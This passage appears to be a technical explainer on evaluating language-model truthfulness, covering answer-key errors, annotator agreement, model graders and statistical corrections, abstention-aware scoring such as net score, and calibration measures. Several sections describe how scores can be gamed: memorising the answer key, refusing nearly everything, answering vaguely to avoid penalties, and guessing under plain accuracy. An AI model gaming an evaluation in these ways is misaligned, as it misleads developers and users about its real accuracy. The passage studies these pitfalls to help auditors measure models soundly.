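Errors in an answer key can place Model A, which makes no mistakes, behind Model B, which matches the wrong reference answers. Model B could match them because it learned from the same web pages as the question writers, or because it memorised the key. Each faulty question can take a mark from one model and give one to the other, so in the worst case a key with 3% errors shifts the gap between them by six percentage points. A longer test with the same error rate can shift the gap by just as much.

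The auditor only needs to recheck the 30 questions on which the models' answers differ. On ten of these, the key is right and B is wrong, and on the other 20, the key is wrong and B matches it. The remaining 970 questions cannot change the ranking, because both models give the same answer. Checking the 30 against fresh sources would show that A is ahead.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

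When a question calls for judgement, such as whether a summary is accurate, test makers often have two people (annotators) mark the same answers separately. In this made-up example, two annotators mark 100 answers.

| | B marks true | B marks false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks true | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A marks false | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, but two people who mark nearly everything true will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that allows for this:

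κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If A and B independently mark 90% and 88% of answers true, they will both mark an answer true 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2% of the time and both mark it false 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of the time. So *p*ₑ is 0.804, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

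The low kappa reflects a real weakness in identifying false answers, which are what the auditor wants to find. The annotators agreed on only six of the 16 answers that at least one of them marked false. If each annotator had marked half the answers false, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Because kappa depends on how common falsehoods are, an auditor should publish the table with it.

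In Guo's figures, the two ImageNet projects agreed on whether a label was right for 86% of images. One found 11.1% of labels wrong and the other 15.7%. Given those error rates, 86% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.4.

When agreement between annotators is low, the instructions may be unclear or the question may have no single answer. Annotators can also share a mistake, so high agreement does not prove that the key is right.

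### What to do when experts disagree

When graders disagree, someone more senior often decides. For *SALUS* (2026), two doctoral students separately judged whether the reference answers in a database-query test were correct, and two professors settled their disagreements. The team also compared its judgements with outside lists of known errors and rechecked any that differed. This comparison can catch mistakes that both students made, which a professor who sees only the disagreements would miss.

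Experts still disagree on some questions after comparing their evidence. Dropping these questions, as OpenAI did, makes marking easier, but the test then doesn't cover disputed matters. The key could instead accept several answers or a range, or it could record the spread of opinion, so that a claim accepted by seven of ten experts counts as 70% accepted. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) applies this last approach to graders by comparing the spread of a grader's ratings with the spread of human ratings.

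When a label is unclear, the auditor can also calculate the result under each possible verdict. Guo did this for the images that all 66 models got wrong, some of which had no clear label. The share of wrong labels was 60% if every unclear label was counted as right and 63% if every one was counted as wrong. If the choice of verdict changes which model comes first, the auditor should report that the test can't separate the top models.

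### How model graders work

Few auditors can pay people to mark tens of thousands of answers, so most use a model as the grader. The prompt for SimpleQA's grader contains the question, the reference answer, the response, and examples of the three possible grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, because the added claim contradicts the reference answer even though it is hedged.

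Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. In the third-person check, 15 of the 56 "incorrect" verdicts were wrong. The two results are compatible because nearly all the answers in the third-person check were correct, so the grader's mistakes on a small share of them made up about a quarter of the "incorrect" verdicts.

To find responses that were hard for the grader, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read those with the least consistent grades. Some responses gave the right answer but added details or corrected the question. Others said that the information did not exist, which a grader might misclassify as a false claim or a refusal. Haas and colleagues revised the prompt to have the grader judge only the part that answers the question, and to count a response as not attempted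 if it lists several candidates without choosing one, so that a model gets no credit for listing guesses.

### How often graders agree with people

Grading is easiest when the grader only has to match a response to a list. Monperrus gave five models his list of known falsehoods and asked which of those falsehoods appeared in each biography. GPT-4o mini found 34% of the falsehoods he had marked, and three-quarters of its flags were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each found 87.5%, but about a third of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong, while almost all of Gemini's were right. The models could not have found new falsehoods this way, because the list contained only those he already knew about.

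Graders do worse when there is no reference answer. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between pairs of chatbot responses and agreed with people's choices 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. People's preferences are also a poor guide to truth, since someone may prefer a well-written falsehood.

A grader may work from documents instead of a key. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 claims that an automated verifier had rejected after comparing them with a set of guidelines. Of these, 284 contradicted the guidelines, 235 were consistent with them and had been wrongly rejected, 50 were correct according to an outside source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Trusting the verifier would have more than doubled the count of false claims. People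 also need to check some of the accepted claims, because checking only the rejected ones cannot reveal falsehoods that the verifier missed.

A grader's random mistakes tend to balance out when an auditor compares two models, but a bias towards one kind of answer does not. Lee, Zeng and colleagues note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that an answer's length and style may influence a grader. If a grader wrongly fails 10% of true short answers but only 5% of true long ones, a model that writes briefly will look less truthful than it is.

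The grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises accuracy with Youden's J. This is the share of correct answers that a grader passes plus the share of incorrect answers that it fails, minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. On a set of biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B.

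When a grader chooses between two answers, auditors should run each pair in both orders in case the order affects the result. They should also avoid having a model grade its own answers, or at least have people check a sample. GPT-4.1 graded every model in the SimpleQA Verified results, including itself, although a fixed answer key leaves less room for favouritism. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* recommends naming the grader and its provider with any score, because a different grader can produce a different result.

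### Correcting for a faulty grader

If auditors know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its total. Imagine a grader that flags 12% of answers as false. Earlier checks by people showed that it catches 80% of real falsehoods (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true answers (its specificity), so it wrongly flags the other 5%. If *f* is the true share of falsehoods, then

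0.12 = 0.80*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model graders:

*f* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*f* = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 9.3%

In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 93 would be false. The grader would correctly flag 75 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 907 true answers, for a total of 120 flags.

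Without correction, this grader overstates the share of falsehoods when the true share is below 20% and understates it when the true share is above 20%. It would therefore make a model's progress look smaller than it is. If the true share fell from 20% to 4%, the flagged share would fall only from 20% to 8%.

The corrected figure has a wider margin than the raw one, because auditors have to estimate the grader's error rates as well. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin that Lee and colleagues use is

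1.96/*J* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *f*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *f*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₂)

Here *p* is the share of the *n* graded answers that were flagged, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ false answers, and *t* is the specificity measured on *m*₂ true answers. *J* is Youden's J, which is 0.75 in this case. Dividing by *J* widens the margin, and the result becomes very unstable as *J* approaches zero.

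Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and people check 400 of them, of which about 37 are false and 363 are true. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of 3.3 points. The 400 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 2.9 points, so using the grader makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than human checks alone. With a large human sample, unlimited model grading and a grader that is right 90% of the time on both true and false answers, the corrected estimate is more precise only if between 17% and 83% of answers are false. If the grader is right 95% of the time, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. In their test on human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven graders did better than human checks alone, but on an easier test even GPT-4.1 mini did.

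The correction is most useful when auditors can reuse error rates they have already measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs, and the model correctly judged 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes the rates were the same throughout. Because only 70 of the labelled pairs were similar, the model's true accuracy on similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 95%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals.

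Reusing a grader's error rates across models is riskier. Suppose models A and B both give false answers 10% of the time, and the grader has the error rates above on A's answers but passes only 90% of B's true answers. It flags 12.5% of A's answers and 17% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 10% for A and 16% for B, which widens the gap from 4.5 points to 6 even though the models are equally accurate. In Fiedler's biology test, sharing error rates made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. Auditors who compare models should therefore have people check a sample of each model's answers.

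### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference, another way to combine many model grades with a few human checks. The auditor starts with the grader's result for all the answers, then uses the human-checked sample to estimate the error in that result.

For example, a grader flags 12% of 10,000 answers, and people check a random 400. In that sample, the grader wrongly flags eight answers (2%) and misses four falsehoods (1%). It therefore overcounts by one percentage point, and the estimate is 12% − 1% = 11%. The 95% margin is

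1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/10,000 + 0.0299/400) ≈ 1.8 points

The variance of the difference between the human and model verdicts is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299. The 400 human verdicts alone would also give 11%, but with a margin of error of 3.1 points. To match the smaller margin without the model grader, people would have to check about 1,150 answers.

The gain shrinks quickly as disagreement grows. A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces the loss by giving less weight to an unreliable grader. In Fiedler's notation, the estimate is

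*Ȳ*cal + λ(*p̂*test − *p̂*cal)

*Ȳ*cal is the share of sampled answers that people marked false, *p̂*cal is the share of those same answers that the grader flagged, and *p̂*test is the share of all the other answers that it flagged. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the grader's flags. PPI++ uses the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise.

The table compares the margins, in percentage points, when the grader and people disagree on 3% of the sample and when they disagree on 8%. The 8% is made up of 4.5% false alarms and 3.5% misses, so the estimate is still 11%.

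| Method | 3% disagreement | 8% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human checks alone | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 2.5 |

At 8% disagreement, the original method is hardly better than the human checks alone. PPI++ still helps as much as about 220 extra human checks would. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* describes a further refinement that trains a classifier to predict where the grader and people will agree.

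Prediction-powered inference requires people to check a random sample of the same answers that the grader marks. If they check last year's answers instead, and the model has since become more truthful, the estimate can be wrong. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains accurate in that case, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people have checked a sample of the current batch, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is better when they have checked only an earlier one.

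Both methods treat the human verdicts as the truth, so neither can correct a mistake that the people make when they check the answers.

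## Scoring short factual answers when the model may decline

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline, for example by replying "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) counted all three outcomes for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an instruction never to decline.

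| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten was right.

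### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 marks on average, while declining scores zero. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model should never decline if the goal is the highest accuracy. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

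Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests used on popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score replies to real users out of 10. Its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" would get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that replaces wrong answers with refusals can appear to make a model worse.

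### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each question should state a confidence target *t*, a probability of being right above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 mark, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

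This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 marks. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right should decline, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 marks on average. With an 80% chance, it should answer, for an average gain of 0.2 marks.

An equivalent version gives 1 mark for a right answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. It is easier to explain because if *t* is 0.75, a guess scores better on average than declining only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

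Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, including versions of the American SAT and Indian entrance examinations. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that tests state the penalty in the prompt and that mainstream tests adopt it, since few developers take notice of separate tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily will score best when the penalty is low, and a more cautious one will score best when it is high. A model that knows the penalty can adjust when it answers, so one model could in principle score best at every level.

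Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposal. People rarely state a confidence target when they ask a chatbot something, so the test doesn't show how a model behaves in ordinary use. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, although inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry.

### How many questions a model has no basis for answering

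The case for allowing refusals is stronger if some errors are unavoidable without them. The bound on facts that appear once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, gives a rough idea of how many. In full, it states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, each a question with a reply. *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by *N*. *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to replies and how often those replies occur in the training text.

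The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the examples concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further examples will probably concern people who have not appeared at all, and a model can only guess those people's birthdays.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one correct wording, and that every possible answer is equally likely and independent of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, but expect more errors when it does not hold.

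The correction terms matter for small collections of facts. Suppose *s* is 20% and δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0%, close to the 20% minimum given by the simple rule that the error rate should be at least *s*. With one million examples, it is only 7.7%.

A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar. Its δ would then be large, because the training text contains answers for such people, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors. The result also doesn't explain why models often invent references to articles, even though most real articles appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of articles.

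### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring rule in the prompt. All four declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 3 and 9 marks respectively, all four scored below zero, the score a program would get by always answering "I don't know".

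The average score under the rule can also be written as

share of questions answered × (share of answers that are right − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

A model therefore scores above zero at *t* = 0.75 only if more than 75% of the answers it gives are right.

The same experiment included a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answered twice, compared its answers and declined if they were inconsistent. On the bare questions, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it also cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% (calculated by subtracting the published net scores from accuracy). A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it raises the score from 5 to 28 out of 100 when each wrong answer loses a mark.

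Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, questions whether more refusals mean that a model is following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion weights) and varied the instructions and the threshold separately. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models decline slightly less often.

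Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, unless its estimate of being right has changed. In the worst case, decisions on up to 40% of one version's questions broke this pattern.

One explanation is that small models can't tell how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by giving them that probability and asking whether to submit the answer or abstain. The models still barely responded to the threshold, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. These results may not carry over to larger models, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond. Even so, an auditor should ask the same questions at several thresholds before concluding that a model adjusts to the stakes. Training with one fixed penalty may not help, because it builds in a single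 attitude to risk, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out.

### F1, net score and hallucination rate

Haas and colleagues rank models on SimpleQA Verified by an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low, and it simplifies to

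F1 = 2 × right/(all questions + attempted questions)

A wrong answer lowers F1 by increasing the number of attempts, but the penalty is mild. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so weaker models can gain from less certain guesses. A model with an F1 of 56% gains from any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right, while for a model with an F1 of 28% the threshold is 14%.

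Two models from the 2025 results show how much information F1 can leave out. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores (right minus wrong) are calculated from the published figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 |

Their F1 scores are almost identical, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

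Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers directly. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A model grader sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply is partially correct if it is accurate but too imprecise, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. The main score is

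net score = 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions

The net score uses the rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* = 0.5, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer 0.5/0.5 = 1. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a refusal or partial answer counts as zero. A model therefore raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score is the average number of points per question multiplied by 100.

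The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partially correct + declined)

This formula leaves out right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It doesn't measure what share of the model's answers are right. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 10 right and 10 wrong, and declines 80. A's hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%, and B's is 10/90, or 11%. Yet 89% of A's answers are right, compared with half of B's.

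Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions answered wrongly, which would be 10% for both A and B. Readers need to check the definition before comparing rates from different tests.

### Two leading models under three penalties

As of 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Gemini 4 Carbon (High) the top net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46, both at their "Max" setting. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. When the test began in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and only three of 36 models scored above zero, although the questions have changed since then.

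The published figures are enough to work out the rest. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that about 22% of its answers were wrong, leaving 10% declined or partially correct. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% give two equations:

right − wrong = 54

wrong = 0.11 × (100 − right)

Solving them gives about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong, with the other 37% declined or partially correct. The table applies three penalties to these shares. All its figures except the published 68, 46 and 54 are calculated from rounded values, so they could be off by a point or two.

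| Marks lost per wrong answer | Threshold *t* | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | **68** | 59 |
| 1 (net score) | 0.5 | 46 | **54** |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | **45** |

The ranking reverses at a penalty of about half a mark, equivalent to a threshold of about 35%. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer harms the user less than that, perhaps because it is easy to check, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better otherwise. At a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 scores barely above zero, because only about 76% of the answers it attempted were right.

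The calculation assumes that the models would answer the same questions under every penalty, but they might not. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once both were prompted to guess, and Gemini 4 Carbon might likewise gain accuracy by attempting some of the questions it declined. To find out, the auditor would have to rerun the test with each penalty in the prompt.

### How these scores can mislead

Changing the wording of the prompt can affect results more than changing the model. When Epoch AI asked SimpleQA Verified questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the old scores.

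The change makes sense for measuring how much a model can recall, because a cautious model no longer loses marks for facts it could have guessed. But the new scores don't measure whether a model declines when it should. A wrong reply to that prompt is also a poor example of a falsehood, since the prompt asked for a guess. An auditor who wants to measure truthfulness should use a prompt that permits refusals and publish its exact wording with the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can apply whatever penalty they choose.

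A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly everything. One that answers a single question correctly and declines the other 5,999 has a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon (High) has the lowest rate on the November page, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The net score only partly prevents this tactic. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 at launch. Including such a model in every results table would show readers which systems score worse than one that never answers.

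A model can also avoid the penalty by answering vaguely. Under the SimpleQA Verified marking instructions, if the correct figure is about 120,000, "100k" counts as wrong but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. The vague answer would still give the user a false impression. Auditors can check for such answers by reading a sample of the replies that the grader marked as not attempted.

Memorising answers from the answer key helps a model more when wrong answers are penalised, because replacing a wrong answer with a memorised right one earns a point and avoids the penalty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, memorising 2% of the answers could add eight points to a score out of 100.

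Keeping some questions private helps detect contamination. Artificial Analysis found that the net scores of 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, which gives no sign of a widespread advantage on the public set. But a single contaminated model may not be noticeable in an average, so auditors should compare the two scores for each model.

Questions that nearly every model answers correctly raise all the scores and make the differences between models look smaller. Artificial Analysis removed such questions for version 1.1, and most models' scores fell. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, for a net score of 40. If the test makers remove 20 questions that every model got right, the model now has 40 right and 20 wrong out of 80, and its net score drops to 25. The model has not changed, so a trend that spans both versions would be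 misleading.

High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question truthfully has a measured accuracy of 97%. Its score falls to 97 − 9 = 88 at a penalty of 3, and to 70 at a penalty of 9. A model that declined those faulty questions would score 97 at every penalty. An auditor therefore has to check the key more carefully when the penalty is higher.

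## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model can follow a confidence target only if it can estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The estimates are calibrated if, at every level of confidence *p*,

P(the answer is right, given that the confidence is *p*) = *p*

### The reliability diagram and calibration error

The auditor needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. To draw a reliability diagram, the auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots one point per bin. The point's horizontal position is the average confidence in the bin, and its height is the share of answers that were right. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

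Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The first point is 20 percentage points below the diagonal, and the second is on it. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin/all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

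The model got 130 of the 200 answers right, or 65%. If it had given the same answers but stated 65% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero. A developer could get a perfect ECE by replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy, but this would remove any information the original confidences gave about which answers were more likely to be right.

### Scores that reward the true probability

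The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. To prove this, suppose an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model reports *p*. The expected score is

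*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The model can't change the last term. The squared term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so reporting *q* is best.

Squaring the difference is essential because the absolute difference between *p* and *y* would reward exaggerated confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 if it reported 70%, but a better (lower) score of 0.30 if it reported 100%.

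The log score is also proper. It is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one, again with lower scores better. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. When confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score rises from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% confidence, the log score is infinite, so one such mistake makes a model's average infinite. The log score may suit an auditor who cares most about false certainty, but one error in the answer key could decide the result, so the Brier score is safer when the key is imperfect.

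### Why calibration needs a measure of discrimination beside it

The Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's overall accuracy. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and *a*. It is high when the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The split is exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

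For the model above, uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02. The bins' accuracies, 70% and 60%, are each five points from 65%, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. The Brier score is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245.

The table compares this model with two others that also get 130 of 200 answers right. One always states 65% confidence. The other states 95% confidence on 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 35% on the other 100, of which 35 are right.

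| | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Always states 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| States 95% or 35% | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The second and third models have the same perfect ECE, but only the third helps a user decide which answers to check. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

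The first model has a worse Brier score than the second, but its confidence contains more information. If the developer relabels its 90% answers as 70%, the reliability term drops to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.225, slightly better than always stating 65%. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the confidences. For the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't show that the percentages are right.

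Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%.

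| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by stating 50% every time. Calculated from the table, the Brier score's components are about 0.09 for uncertainty, 0.27 for reliability and 0.01 for resolution, so most of the score comes from overconfidence. But the model tended to be more confident about the conjectures it settled, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures (24%) for which it stated at least 75% confidence, and five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could reasonably use the model's stated confidence to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many attempts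 would succeed.

The test probably overstates how overconfident the model is in general. The model kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, which favours those it had overrated, and nobody saw its lower estimates. Several of the proofs also shared a method, so the nine successes are not independent.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

All these measures require a number for each answer, and auditors can obtain it in several ways.

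| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | None |
| Stated number | Ordinary chat access | A few tokens or a second query |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Ordinary chat access | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Chat access and a way to compare meanings | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
| Internal signals | The model's internal state | Little, once someone has trained a probe |

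**Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. The product tends to be low for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.72, or about 0.85. Both figures are based on a single wording, so they can understate a model's confidence in a fact when it splits its probability between several ways of expressing that fact.

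Raw token probabilities often need adjusting. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and read GPT-4o's probabilities for the four options. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. The best constant, 4.1, reduces 1,000-to-1 odds between two options to about 5 to 1. The adjusted probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

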